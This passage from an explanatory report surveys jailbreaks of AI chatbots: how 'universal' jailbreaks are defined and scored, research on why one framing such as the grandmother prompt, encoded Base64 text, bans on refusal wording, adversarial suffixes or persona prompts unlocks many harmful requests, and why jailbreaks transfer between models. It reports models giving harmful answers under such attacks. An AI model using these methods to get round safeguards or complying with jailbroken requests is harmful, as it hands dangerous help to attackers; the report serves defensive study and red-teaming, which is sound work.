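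The test was also stricter than the definition in one respect, because it required answers to all ten questions, while nine out of ten could reasonably count as a vast majority. Suppose a technique gets answers to 63 of 72 biology requests (87.5%) and to nine of the ten questions in a fixed challenge, and its answers contain about 60% of the detail that an unguarded model would give. Whether it counts as universal depends on which standard is applied.

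| Definition | Requirement | Is the technique universal? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | One prompt answers every question in the challenge | No |
| All requests that the developer supplies | No failures | No, if the developer supplied all 72 |
| Timm and colleagues | More than 75% of a domain | Yes |
| Sharma and colleagues | Vast majority of a domain, in high detail | Yes on breadth, doubtful on detail |
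| Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) | Unblocks an entire class of harmful behaviours | Probably |

Conversely, OpenAI could call a jailbreak universal when FAR.AI would not. A prompt tuned to five known questions might get a model to answer all of them and win OpenAI's prize, yet succeed on only 45 of the 72 requests (62.5%) in the wider domain.

A jailbreak's success rate on a large, varied list of questions is better evidence for a claim about a whole domain than its results on a short list. A short list is easier to run and to grade carefully, and it suits a contest that needs a clear winner. But winning shows only that the technique works on that list, and how far the result extends to the domain depends on how well the questions represent it.

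### Minor, narrow and universal

Anthropic now sorts jailbreaks by kind and gives no percentage. On 12 June 2026 it was still using two kinds. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) contrasts universal jailbreaks, which "very broadly bypass" a model's safeguards, with non-universal ones that bring out some information in specific circumstances. By 30 June there were three:

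- A minor jailbreak gets an answer to a request in the safety margin, which the classifiers block only as a precaution.
- A narrow harmful jailbreak unblocks a specific behaviour that the safeguards exist to stop, and little else.
- A universal jailbreak unblocks a wide range of such behaviours.

This division combines two measurements. "Minor" refers to how dangerous the answers are, while "narrow" and "universal" refer to how many requests the technique unlocks. A technique that unlocked the whole safety margin and nothing beyond it would be very broad but still minor. One that worked on half of the dangerous requests in a domain would be too broad to call narrow but well short of most thresholds for universal.

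Anthropic also had a stake in the new category of minor jailbreaks. It introduced the category in the same post where it classed every reported jailbreak of Fable 5 as minor, after the government had restricted the model because of one of them. The distinction is still sensible, because counting the requests a jailbreak unlocks means little if most of them were harmless to begin with.

The choice of requests is therefore as important as the threshold. In a later description of its classifiers, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into prohibited uses such as ransomware, high-risk uses that security professionals share with criminals, low-risk uses such as scanning publicly accessible systems, and benign uses such as debugging. If half of a test set were low-risk requests, a technique that unlocked only those would score 50% without producing anything Anthropic is much concerned about,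 so a test of universality should draw on the prohibited and high-risk groups.

Some newer schemes use degrees instead of a cutoff. Anthropic's draft severity scale grades universality by the number of distinct offensive tasks on which one technique works. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, proposed a rating system in November 2026 that also grades a jailbreak's scope. Degrees suit the evidence better than a yes or no, because a technique that scores 74% isn't much safer than one that scores 76%.

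### A fixed string or a strategy

So far *T* has been a single thing that stays the same, but people mean different things by "the same". *T* can be a fixed string that the user copies word for word around every request. It can also be a strategy, such as inventing a sympathetic relative, which the user has to write from scratch each time. The grandmother prompt falls between these extremes, since most of its text can be reused.

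OpenAI's contest requires one prompt, which is close to a fixed string of text. Sharma and colleagues define a universal jailbreak as an approach, which allows the wording to change. Timm and colleagues break jailbreaks down into building blocks. They call a combination with every detail fixed a variant, and they run and score these variants. Two variants that share most of their parts can both count as universal, so a hundred universal jailbreaks on a model may represent fewer than a hundred different ideas.

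A strategy, unlike a fixed string, can be described so vaguely that it fits every successful jailbreak. "Make the request look innocent" covers the grandmother, the novelist and the hacker who says he owns the server. If that counted as a single strategy, almost every model would have a universal jailbreak, and we could no longer use the word "universal" to describe how easily a person can move from one request to the next.

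One way to settle doubtful cases is to give the technique to a second person who has no special skill in writing prompts. If that person can adapt it to a new request in a minute or two and usually succeed, the rewording is a small change and the strategy is universal. If each new request takes the technique's inventor an evening, success depends mostly on the inventor's skill. This test would be easy to set up, but nobody seems to run it routinely.

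The distinction also matters to defenders. Timm and colleagues expected exact copies of public prompts to work less well because developers patch widely shared ones, so they usually took an idea from a public prompt and built something new around it. But developers don't always block exact copies. *Security Stress Test* (2026), also from FAR.AI, describes a public jailbreak made for an earlier DeepSeek model that worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

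### Searching afresh for every request

An automated attack can go further than rewording. A program sends a harmful request, revises the prompt based on the refusal, and tries again until the model answers. Fifty requests may produce fifty unrelated prompts. The program stays the same and its user needs no skill, but none of the prompts is reusable.

Sharma and colleagues' phrase "potentially automated" seems to include such a program. Timm and colleagues exclude it from the first version of their tests, along with all other dynamic methods, which they define as those that search repeatedly against the target model and adapt to its responses. They consider these methods too expensive to run on so many requests. A program that rewrites each request once, without seeing the target's response, still counts as static and is allowed.

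Cost is a good reason to keep the two apart. If finding a technique takes *F* tries and each request then takes *c* more, a project with *N* requests needs

*F* + *N* × *c*

tries in all. Say that a reusable string takes 500 tries to find and one try per request after that. Fifty requests then need 550 tries. A program that starts again each time and needs 200 tries per request will use 10,000. Every failed try is also a chance for the provider to notice the account and close it.

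Without a limit on tries, even repeating a plain request could count as a universal jailbreak. In the experiment on Llama 2-7B described earlier, asking a hundred times without any jailbreak produced at least one harmful answer to half of the requests. With more tries, this approach might pass a 75% threshold on that model. An automated method can fairly count as universal if it reaches the threshold within a fixed number of tries per request, and the claim should include that number.

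Results can also seem to conflict because one study included such searches and another did not. Timm and colleagues found no universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026, but AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* mentions one that got the same model to help with cyberattacks. Both can be true, because the leaderboard covered static attacks made from a fixed list of parts, and whoever found the other jailbreak may have used a different method or a looser definition.

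### Where a domain ends

A technique may get a model to answer nearly every request about computer intrusion but fail on every request about pathogens. Most definitions would count it as universal, because they apply to one domain at a time. Timm and colleagues found many universal jailbreaks for Grok 4.5 in four of their domains and none in biology.

The same technique looks weak when the domains are pooled. If it worked on all 72 cyber requests and nothing else, it would score 20% on the full list of 360. 0DIN's measure would penalise it too, because its subjects range from nerve agents to the text of *Harry Potter*, and a technique that can't move between categories gets zero for the part of the score that measures transfer. A narrower domain makes a technique look more universal. The technical half of the leaderboard's cyber requests is divided into six groups of six, one of which is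 about overloading websites with traffic. A technique that worked only on that group would be "universal" within it but would cover 8% of the domain's 72 requests.

No natural boundary settles how much a jailbreak must cover to count as universal. The best argument for using whole domains is that a person planning serious harm usually needs many different answers within one field and few outside it. Somebody trying to grow a pathogen gains nothing from a jailbreak's ability to produce malware as well. "Universal in cybersecurity" is therefore a complete and useful description, but "universal" alone can lead readers to assume too much. FAR.AI's launch post, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), describes a cheap attack on Grok 4.5 that drew out harmful information "across every domain we tested". Readers could easily take that to mean a universal jailbreak in biology, which the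 full results don't contain.

### Questions and long tasks

Most tests of universality use questions with written answers. Timm and colleagues sent each prompt through an ordinary chat, sometimes with a scripted follow-up, and gave the models no tools. A jailbreak that passes such a test may still fail when the model works as an agent on a long task, because the safeguards can intervene at every step. If a technique has a 90% chance of getting past the safeguards at each step, and the steps are independent, it gets through twenty steps only 12% of the time.

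Real steps aren't independent, so an estimate that assumes they are could be too low or too high. An agent that has agreed to the first stage may be more likely to continue, as the models in Meincke and colleagues' experiment were after answering a milder question. But a classifier gets more evidence of the user's intent from twenty steps than from a single question. To measure the overall effect, the set of requests has to include long tasks. The UK AI Security Institute included them when it tested GPT-5.5, and The Decoder reports that the institute's jailbreak also worked in multi-step agent scenarios, a stronger result than success on questions alone.

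How much a failure on long tasks should count depends on the domain. In biology, a person does the laboratory work and may want only accurate written answers from the model, but in computer intrusion the model can do the work itself. The operator in Cisco Talos's logs who attacked surveillance cameras had his assistant carry out thousands of actions. A technique that got every question about cameras answered but failed at the agent's first login would have been much less useful to him.

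## Why one framing can unlock many different requests

The grandmother framing worked for both napalm and malware, which suggests that refusals on different subjects depend on something they share, and that a framing can disturb it. If refusal training taught a model to refuse each dangerous subject separately, a trick that unlocked napalm would not help with malware.

Researchers have offered three main explanations. The first is that training a model to refuse may conflict with other training goals or cover too few kinds of text. The second is that a signal inside the model controls refusal on many subjects. The third is that the helpful assistant is a character the model can stop playing. All three could be true, since training might create the signal and a change of character might weaken it. But they lead to different predictions about which jailbreaks will work and what would stop them.

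### Conflicts and gaps in training

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed two ways for refusal training to fail, which they called competing objectives and mismatched generalisation.

Competing objectives arise because a chatbot goes through several kinds of training. In pretraining, it learns to predict text. Developers then train it to follow instructions and to refuse harmful requests. These goals are usually compatible, but a prompt can make them conflict, so that refusing would also mean disobeying a harmless instruction or continuing the text in a very unlikely way. Refusal is only a tendency, so the chatbot sometimes complies instead. The conflict doesn't depend on the subject of the request, so a prompt that creates it for napalm should also create it for malware.

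Mismatched generalisation happens because pretraining includes far more kinds of text than refusal training does. A model can therefore understand a request in a form for which it has seen no examples of refusal, and it then responds as it would to any other request. Here too the subject matters little, because a user can put almost any request into that form.

Both ideas fit the grandmother prompt. The user gave Clyde a harmless instruction, to speak as a loving grandmother, and a refusal in the language of a content policy would have violated it. Such refusals are also rare in bedtime stories told by fictional grandmothers. Refusal training in early 2023 probably covered plenty of blunt requests for weapons but very few requests for bedtime stories about working in napalm production.

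Nobody ran an experiment on Clyde to test whether the trick worked because of competing objectives or mismatched generalisation. If competing objectives were the cause, the trick should have worked less well when the user kept the story but let the grandmother decline to answer. If mismatched generalisation was the cause, adding similar stories to the refusal training examples should have stopped it.

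Wei and colleagues ran such comparisons with other jailbreaks. They tested 30 prompting methods, including a plain request as a control, on GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3, using 32 harmful requests and grading the answers by hand. When one method told the model to begin its answer with an enthusiastic opening, GPT-4 complied with 22% of the requests. With a neutral greeting instead, the figure fell to 6%. Another method, which banned the usual wording of a refusal, succeeded 25% of the time. The reversed rules, which invited the model to apologise, never succeeded. The samples are small (22% against 6% is seven answers against two), but both differences are in the direction that competing objectives would predict.

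One test of mismatched generalisation used Base64, a standard way of encoding data as letters, digits and a few symbols. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 34% of the encoded requests. The less capable GPT-3.5 Turbo did so for only 3%, mostly because it couldn't understand the encoded text. GPT-4 was more vulnerable because it was capable enough to read Base64, which its refusal training apparently hadn't covered.

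The strongest prompt combined several of these methods and got GPT-4 to answer 94% of the requests and Claude v1.3 to answer 81%. On another 317 requests, which the researchers hadn't seen when they designed the attacks, the rates were 93% and 87%. These rates would pass the 75% threshold that Timm and colleagues use for a universal jailbreak, although Wei and colleagues counted any answer on the forbidden topic and didn't grade its accuracy.

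Role-play worked less consistently. The best persona prompt from the Jailbreak Chat website succeeded with 97% of the 32 requests on GPT-3.5 Turbo, 75% on GPT-4 and none on Claude v1.3, while the "evil confidant" prompt failed with every request on both GPT-4 and Claude. Wei and colleagues cite evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude to refuse harmful role-play. They write that every role-play attack had a 0% success rate on Claude, though their own results show a 9% rate for one persona prompt.

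Mismatched generalisation explains Claude's resistance well, because Anthropic seems to have closed the gap by covering these personas in training. The fix was crude, because Claude also refused a harmless request that used one of them. It was also narrow, since for each of the 32 requests at least one of the other attacks still worked.

The main weakness of both ideas is that almost any successful jailbreak can be described, after the event, as a conflict between goals or a gap in coverage. Wei and colleagues had no access to the leading models' internals and acknowledged that their confirmation was indirect. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025), which tries to make the two ideas more precise, still calls the reasons for these failures "insufficiently understood".

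*Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) predicts more specifically that techniques a model resists one at a time can succeed in combination, because the combination is less like the examples in refusal training. This could explain why Wei and colleagues' combined prompts did so well. But a combined prompt also contains more instructions that compete with refusing, so its success fits either explanation.

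### A shared signal for refusal

Looking inside the model gives a more direct test. As a model processes text, it represents it as long lists of numbers called activations. You can picture each list as an arrow in a space with thousands of dimensions. A "direction" is one way an arrow can point in that space, and how far an activation extends along a direction often corresponds to some feature of the text, such as its language or sentiment.

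A made-up example with two numbers instead of thousands shows why this could matter for universal jailbreaks. Suppose the direction for refusal is (0.6, 0.8). An activation's score is how far it extends along that direction, which we find by multiplying the matching numbers and adding the results. A napalm request with activation (6, 3) scores 0.6 × 6 + 0.8 × 3 = 6. Suppose also that the model refuses whenever the score is above 3, and that a certain framing adds (1, −7) to every activation.

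| Request | Activation | Refusal score | Activation with framing | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Napalm | (6, 3) | 6 | (7, −4) | 1 |
| Malware | (−2, 9) | 6 | (−1, 2) | 1 |
| Bread recipe | (4, −3) | 0 | (5, −10) | −5 |

The napalm and malware requests have very different activations but the same refusal score. The framing lowers every score by 5, which puts both requests below the threshold even though the framing contains nothing specific to napalm or malware.

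Real models have something like this. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) examined 13 open-weight chat models with between 1.8 billion and 72 billion parameters, and found in each a single direction with a strong influence on refusal. Suppressing activity along this direction largely stopped the models from refusing a set of 100 harmful requests on varied subjects. Adding activity along it made them refuse harmless requests, and one declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction therefore helps cause refusals, since changing the activity along it could make them either less or more common.

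The theory can explain universal jailbreaks only if a prompt can also lower the signal, and the evidence for that is thinner. Arditi and colleagues tested one small model, Qwen 1.8B, with one adversarial suffix, a nonsensical string added to the end of a request. Across 128 harmful requests, the suffix reduced the signal to about the level seen with harmless requests, while random strings of the same length left it high. The parts of the model that normally contributed most to the signal had shifted their attention from the request to the suffix. This shows how one string could unlock many requests, but the test covered only one string and one model, and it didn't involve role-play.

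The direction also doesn't account for every refusal. With activity along it suppressed, Llama 2 70B gave harmful answers to 62.9% of 159 test requests without its default system prompt, a set of standing instructions that includes safety rules. With those instructions in place, it gave harmful answers to only 4.4%. The reason for the difference isn't clear.

Later researchers have questioned whether there is only one direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) compared 11 kinds of refusal in three models of roughly 7 to 9 billion parameters. These included refusals of requests involving crime or hate speech, questions too vague to answer, and tasks the model couldn't do. The paper compared the directions using the cosine, which is 1 for two directions that match, 0 for two at right angles and −1 for opposites. In Gemma 2 9B, the model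 with the most detailed comparisons in the paper, typical values were between 0.4 and 0.6, and some pairs were nearly at right angles.

Yet when Joad and colleagues pushed the models along any of the 11 directions, the effect was almost the same. The models refused more requests, both harmful and harmless, and the differences were mainly in the style of the refusal, such as a moral judgement, a professional disclaimer or a confused reply. When the researchers removed a component common to all 11 kinds, the models stopped refusing between 70% and 87% of the harmful requests they had previously refused. Removing the direction for an individual kind usually had a much smaller effect. The single-direction account therefore needs correcting, but a framing that weakens the common component could still work on many subjects, even if each subject also has some protection of its own.

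Two studies from 2025, summarised in *Minionese* (2026), a study of safety in many languages, complicate this picture further. Wollschläger and colleagues found whole families of directions that can each control refusal. Zhao and colleagues found that a model represents the harmfulness of a request separately from its decision to refuse, so a jailbreak can suppress the refusal while the model still represents the request as harmful. The original napalm exchange fits this finding, since Clyde warned that the substance was dangerous while listing ingredients, but one screenshot can't establish what was happening inside Clyde.

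### The assistant as a character

The role-play explanation starts from the fact that a language model, before anyone trains it to be an assistant, continues text and can take the part of any character the text suggests. *Role-Play with Large Language Models* (Shanahan et al., 2023) compares this with the game of twenty questions. A person who plays fairly thinks of an object and sticks to it, whereas a chatbot doesn't choose one at the start but makes each answer consistent with the earlier ones, so the range of objects that would fit gradually narrows. The paper suggests that a chatbot likewise never commits to one role, and that the conversation narrows a range of possible roles.

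Applied to jailbreaks, the argument has four steps:

1. Pretraining enables a model to write as a great many characters.
2. Later training makes one of them, the helpful and harmless assistant, the default, but doesn't remove the others.
3. The tendency to refuse belongs largely to the assistant.
4. A prompt that moves the model to another character therefore weakens refusal on every subject that this character would discuss.

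This predicts that the choice of character matters, and that keeping a model close to its default character defeats persona jailbreaks. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) tested both predictions. The team, which included researchers from Anthropic and its fellowship programme, used three open-weight models because it needed access to their activations: Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B.

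The researchers had each model play 275 roles, from consultant and lawyer to ghost and trickster, and answer 240 questions in each role. They then averaged the activations for each role. In all three models, these averages varied most along a line with fantastical characters towards one end and professional ones such as reviewers and consultants towards the other. The default assistant was very close to the professional end. The researchers defined the "Assistant Axis" as the direction from the average of the other roles to the default assistant.

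To connect the axis with jailbreaks, the researchers used 1,100 combinations of a persona and a harmful question, covering 44 categories of harm. The models gave harmful answers to between 0.5% and 4.5% of the questions without a persona, and to between 65.3% and 88.5% with one. The same sort of framing worked across many subjects, as we would expect if the role-play explanation is right. When the researchers pushed the activations towards the assistant end of the axis, the models gave harmful answers much less often. They usually stayed on the topic and gave a harmless answer rather than refusing outright.

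A separate test on Qwen shows that harmful answers depend on which character the model plays, as well as on how far that character is from the assistant. The researchers asked the model to answer a harmless question in character, then asked a harmful one. The further the first answer was from the assistant end, the more often the second was harmful (a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52). But "angel" and "demon" were about equally far from the assistant, and the demon gave more harmful answers, so leaving the assistant's role makes harmful behaviour possible but not inevitable.

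### Holding the model near its default

The same researchers also tried to prevent the change of character with a method they call activation capping. Let *v* be the Assistant Axis, scaled to length 1, and let *p* be the position of an activation *h* along it. The researchers choose a minimum position *τ* and replace *h* with

*h* − min(*p* − *τ*, 0) × *v*.

If *p* is already at or above the minimum, nothing changes. If *τ* is 2 and *p* is −1, the formula adds three units in the direction of the assistant, raising *p* to 2. The method therefore corrects the model only when it stops behaving like the assistant.

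Capping reduced harmful answers to persona jailbreaks by nearly 60% in Qwen and Llama, with no overall loss on four tests of instruction-following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. This is good evidence that the change of character causes many of the harmful answers, because reversing the change removes them. Capping is only a partial defence, since a persona prompt that succeeded 65% of the time would still succeed 26% of the time after a 60% cut. The researchers also chose the best settings by trying many on these same tests, so the improvement may be somewhat smaller on new prompts.

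Lu and colleagues found that a model's position on the axis depends mainly on the user's latest message. In ordinary conversations, messages that revealed emotional distress or asked for writing in a particular voice tended to move models away from their default assistant role, while how-to questions tended to move them back. The grandmother prompt combines grief with a request for a particular voice, so on this evidence it should move a model away from that role, although the researchers didn't test it.

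Practical questions could make a character less reusable by drawing the model back to its usual assistant persona. In one example, a prompt cast Qwen as an information broker who dealt in insider tips, and it consistently supplied unethical information at first. After the user asked for several ordinary explanations, Qwen's activations returned to the assistant's range. It then refused a question about obtaining a false passport in half of the repeated runs. A user who wanted dozens of technical answers from a fictional grandmother might have to keep reminding the model of the story.

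### Whether role-play is a separate mechanism

Evidence from other models supports the idea that personas have a distinct effect. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) describes an internal feature that activates strongly on jailbreaks with a persona. The researchers tested it on 15,000 prompts from the wider collection behind Shen and colleagues' study of jailbreaks in circulation. When a randomly chosen persona jailbreak is compared with a randomly chosen jailbreak of another kind, the feature is stronger on the persona jailbreak about 93% of the time.

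The researchers say that some jailbreaks, such as requests for help with a work of fiction, don't work this way. That may separate two versions of the grandmother trick. Clyde had to change character when the user asked it to speak as the grandmother, but ChatGPT could remain an assistant when Galvin asked it for a film script about a grandmother. The role-play explanation fits the first version better, and the second may have worked more because of competing objectives or gaps in training.

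*Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar pattern in models that researchers had trained to have an "evil" character. Successful jailbreaks that suited the character strongly activated the direction associated with it, whereas direct malicious requests that failed barely did. But the two groups differed in whether they succeeded as well as in whether they used a persona, so the comparison can't show how much of the difference came from the persona. Most chatbots also haven't been trained this way.

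Researchers also disagree about whether all kinds of jailbreaks work in the same way. Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery (2024), in *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, found signs that they do. They calculated the average change each type of jailbreak made to a model's activations, then subtracted it while the model responded to other types that had previously succeeded. Across four open-weight models, average success fell from 100% to 14% or less. Subtracting a random change of the same size left success between 57% and 71%, so disruption alone explains some of the effect but not most of it.

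Researchers have also tested whether jailbreaks succeed by making a request look less harmful to the model. Successful jailbreaks did lower the internal measure of harmfulness in most of the models, but the size of the drop didn't match how well a jailbreak worked. On Qwen 14B, the "evil confidant" persona succeeded with about 97% of requests while lowering the measure relatively little, so a persona can apparently get an answer without disguising what the user wants. A framing that hid the request among writing tasks, including poems, lowered the measure more than most but succeeded with only 30% of requests.

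Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2024), in *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, reached a different conclusion about shared mechanisms. They applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful requests on five open-weight models. They then trained probes, small classifiers that read a model's activations at the end of the prompt, to predict whether an attack would succeed. The probes were right at least 70% of the time on methods included in their training. When the researchers tested them on a method left out of training, average accuracy was typically below 70%, and individual probes often did worse than guessing. Probes predicted results well for left-out methods only on a Mistral model that had no specific safety training.

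Both results can be correct. Ball and colleagues subtracted the difference between a disguised request and a plain one, which pushes the model back towards refusing, as it would the plain request. This can work even if each jailbreak prevented refusal in a different way. The probes had to predict success, and they could easily have learned clues specific to the methods they were trained on. Kirch and colleagues accept that universal features may exist in a form their probes couldn't detect.

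The most likely interpretation is that different jailbreaks work in different ways but have a partly shared effect, a weaker refusal signal. Xu and colleagues add that two attacks with similar success rates can exploit quite different weaknesses and so need different defences.

### How character affects refusal

*Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models* (2026) connects the role-play explanation with the refusal signal. A Llama model normally refused 97.4% of 313 prompts. When the researchers pushed its activations towards a compliant character, refusals fell to 1.6%, although some of the non-refusals were garbled rather than harmful. Removing the character's direction from the activations late in processing brought refusals back to 96.8%, while removing a random direction had no effect. Adding the refusal signal early in processing didn't restore refusals, but adding it later partly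 did. It seems that the model still computed the signal but the change of character then overrode it.

That would explain how one persona can work for many different requests. The persona would only have to stop the model from acting on its recognition of harm, rather than convince it that each thing requested, such as napalm or malware, is harmless. But the researchers changed the activations directly, which is a much stronger and cleaner intervention than a story typed by a user.

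*Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026) suggests that how role-play affects refusal depends on the model's design. Nearly all well-known chatbots are transformers. In models with other designs, a role-play framing added a character component that pointed partly against refusal, with a cosine of −0.30 in one case. Strengthening refusal there reduced the attack's success rate to 38.0%, suppressing the character component left it at 79.5%, and doing both reduced it to 17.5%. Suppressing the character alone was therefore not enough, unlike in the Llama experiment. In the transformers tested, the character component pointed partly in the same direction as refusal, so the same combination might not help an ordinary chatbot.

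Real prompts also mix several elements. *The Safety Relay in Roleplay Jailbreaks* (2026) separates the persona, the fictional scenario and any extra instructions at the end, and finds that the effect of each depends on the context. Prompts counted under a single success rate for "role-play" may therefore work for quite different reasons.

### Newer models that reason

Nearly all the evidence about activations comes from open-weight models that are smaller or older than the leading systems of 2026. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) extracts refusal directions from two somewhat newer models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B. But there is no good replication on leading models that reason before answering. Lu and colleagues used models without reasoning training, except for Qwen, whose "thinking mode" they switched off.

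Reasoning could help a model recognize that the bedtime story is a pretext, or the model might reason in character and find a justification for helping.

The best evidence on newer models is behavioural. In the persuasion experiment by Meincke and colleagues, a family tie nearly doubled compliance among three models that reason before answering, and role-play itself didn't account for the difference. Competing objectives could explain it, since the tie gave the models another reason to help without making the request any safer.

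### Which explanation fits which jailbreak

This suggests that different explanations account for different parts of the grandmother prompt's effect. The change of character best explains why speaking as the grandmother made refusal less likely, and the shared refusal signal explains why the effect could extend from napalm to other subjects. Competing objectives better explains why grief and family ties helped. Mismatched generalisation explains why the exact trick should become less effective once developers add it to their training examples, and why a variation may still work. For jailbreaks that rely mainly on a persona, such as DAN, the role-play explanation has the strongest experimental support, because Lu and colleagues reduced harmful answers by reversing the change of character.

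Other universal techniques need different explanations. Encoded text is the clearest case of mismatched generalisation, because the weakness appeared only in a model that could read the encoding. Prompts that dictate how an answer must begin, or forbid the wording of a refusal, are the clearest cases of competing objectives. The refusal signal best explains nonsensical suffixes, because they contain no character or story and Arditi and colleagues observed a drop in the signal.

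Claims of permission, like those in the hackers' logs that Cisco Talos examined, are harder to classify. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* treats similar excuses, such as saying that a request is for research, as competing objectives. But if a model accepts a hacker's false claim to own a server, its objectives may not conflict, because testing one's own server is legitimate. Its refusal training may then be working as intended, but on false information, and neither a stronger refusal signal nor a more stable character would help it determine who owns the server.

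## When a jailbreak carries over to other models, and when it does not

Clyde ran on OpenAI's technology, so it isn't surprising that the grandmother trick also worked on ChatGPT once Galvin added a layer of fiction. Nearly the same nested story also got past chatbots from several rival companies. This is harder to explain, because those companies build their models separately and a weakness specific to one shouldn't appear in the others.

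### What separately built models share

There are four main candidates for the cause of transfer:

- **Training text.** Developers pretrain their models on overlapping collections of text, so the models may learn the same habits from it.
- **Safety training.** Developers who use similar examples of harmful requests may leave the same gaps.
- **Each other's outputs.** A developer can train one model to imitate another's answers, which is called distillation, and the imitator may pick up the original's weaknesses.
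- **Internal representations.** Two models may organise text in similar ways inside, even if neither copied the other. The "Platonic representation hypothesis" holds that models trained on different data for different purposes are converging on a shared statistical picture of the world.

These causes are compatible, because any of the first three could make two models' representations more alike. *AnchorRep* (Wertheizer, Himelstein and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which overlapping training data leads to both similarity and transfer.

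An experiment on small models casts some doubt on the importance of the data. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) took three models for each of 25 pretraining data "recipes". The three came from separate pretraining runs that differed only in the random seed, which sets a model's starting parameters and the order of its data. The researchers then gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples shuffled differently, which produced 150 models with a billion parameters each. Every model answered each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times, and the researchers checked how closely each pair of models matched in which prompts worked.

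| What the two models share, besides the safety training | Correlation |
|---|---|
| The same pretraining run | 0.984 |
| The same data, but separate pretraining runs | 0.811 |
| Neither the data nor the run | 0.779 |

Sharing the data added only 0.032 to the correlation, while sharing the run added a further 0.173. Even repeated runs from the same seed had an average correlation of 0.844, apparently because tiny differences in the hardware's calculations build up during training. A developer who retrains a model on the same data may therefore need to red-team it again.

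A correlation of 0.779 is still high for two models with different data and different runs. Some jailbreaks are stronger than others, and some requests are easier to get a model to comply with. The 10% of prompts that worked best on one model worked about 92% as often on a model with different data and a different run. The ranking of attacks was much less stable. The best of 91 attack templates on one model was also the best on another run with the same data in only 27% of pairs.

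The experiment provides little evidence about whether safety training is a cause, because the models in each comparison had all learned to refuse from the same examples. The data recipes may also overlap, since some could be different selections from similar sources. The automated judge missed many refusals and put the average non-refusal rate at 53%, which the researchers corrected to 28% after an audit. They labelled 1,200 answers from four models by hand and still found that models from the same run agreed more closely. Nobody has repeated the comparison on large models, where several full pretraining runs would be very expensive.

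### Predicting transfer from similarity

In *Jailbreak Strength and Model Similarity Predict Transferability*, Angell, Brinkmann and He (2025) asked whether two measurements could predict when a jailbreak will carry over to another model. These were how strongly it works on the source model, where it was first tried, and how similar the source is to the target. They used 20 open-weight models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ranging from 500 million to 70 billion parameters. They applied 33 jailbreak techniques to 313 harmful requests, which produced 10,329 prompts, and collected ten answers to each prompt from each model.

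The StrongREJECT judge scored every answer from 0 to 1. A jailbreak's strength on the source is the average of its ten scores, while it succeeds on the target if the best of its ten scores is at least 0.5. Nine refusals and one answer scoring 0.9 would therefore give a strength of 0.09 on the source but count as a success on the target.

To measure similarity, the researchers gave both models 10,000 harmless prompts. For each prompt, they listed its 100 nearest neighbours in each model, meaning the other prompts that the model represented most similarly. The similarity score is the number of prompt-neighbour pairs found in both models' lists, divided by the number found in either. If 50 of every 100 neighbours match, the score is 50/150, or about 0.33. Scores above 0.5 were rare. Because the prompts were harmless, the score didn't depend on how either model refuses.

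The last step was to measure how well a prompt's strength on the source model predicted its success on the target. The researchers' score is the chance that a prompt that succeeded on the target was stronger on the source than one that failed, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The score tended to rise with the similarity between the two models. No pair of highly similar models had a low score, though some dissimilar pairs had high ones. The relationship was tighter among models with at least 14 billion parameters. In a talk about the work, Angell (2026) called the overall correlation "loose".

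When researchers trained source models to imitate a target's answers to harmless requests, the models became more similar and jailbreaks carried over better. This suggests that similarity matters, which correlation alone can't show.

The score measures whether the same prompts work on both models, not how many do, so a well-defended target jailbroken by only 2% of the prompts could still get a high score if those were the strongest prompts on the source. The score also averages the two directions of transfer, which would hide a tendency for jailbreaks to carry over in only one direction. Someone at Angell's talk raised a related objection, that a Llama model would represent harmless prompts almost identically before and after refusal training, yet refuse very differently. Angell accepted that such counterexamples were possible, but thought they made a correlation based on harmless prompts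 more impressive.

Wertheizer and colleagues found a more serious difficulty when they compared how similar 13 models were with how well nonsensical suffixes transferred among them. Within a family of models, similarity and transfer rose together closely, with a rank correlation of 0.91. Between families the correlation was −0.34, so more similar models tended to share fewer jailbreaks. Three other measures of similarity also gave negative correlations between families. The study measured similarity on harmful prompts and tested only one kind of attack, so its result doesn't directly contradict Angell and colleagues'. Still, similarity explains transfer least well between models from different companies, where transfer is most puzzling.

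### Uneven transfer

Xu and colleagues measured how often jailbreaks carry over and whether the same ones do. They used 13 attack methods to write prompts for four source models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-V3, and sent the prompts to three open-weight targets. They also calculated a transfer ratio, the success rate on the target divided by the success rate on the source. Six of the methods show the range of results.

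| Method | How it works, in general terms | Success on targets | Transfer ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Adaptive | A program optimises text within a template | 43.4% | 0.46 |
| PAP | Persuasion in ordinary language | 35.8% | 0.90 |
| PAIR | Another model rewrites the request repeatedly | 28.4% | 1.34 |
| DrAttack | A human-designed strategy, with a model's help | 11.4% | 2.62 |
| GPTFuzzer | A program varies ready-made prompts | 7.8% | 0.31 |
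| CipherChat | Encoded text | 3.7% | 0.14 |

PAIR, DrAttack and one other method had ratios above 1, so their prompts did better on the targets than on the models they were written for. Xu and colleagues think this is probably because the source models were often better defended. A prompt may fail on the well-defended model it was written for and still succeed on one with weaker defenses.

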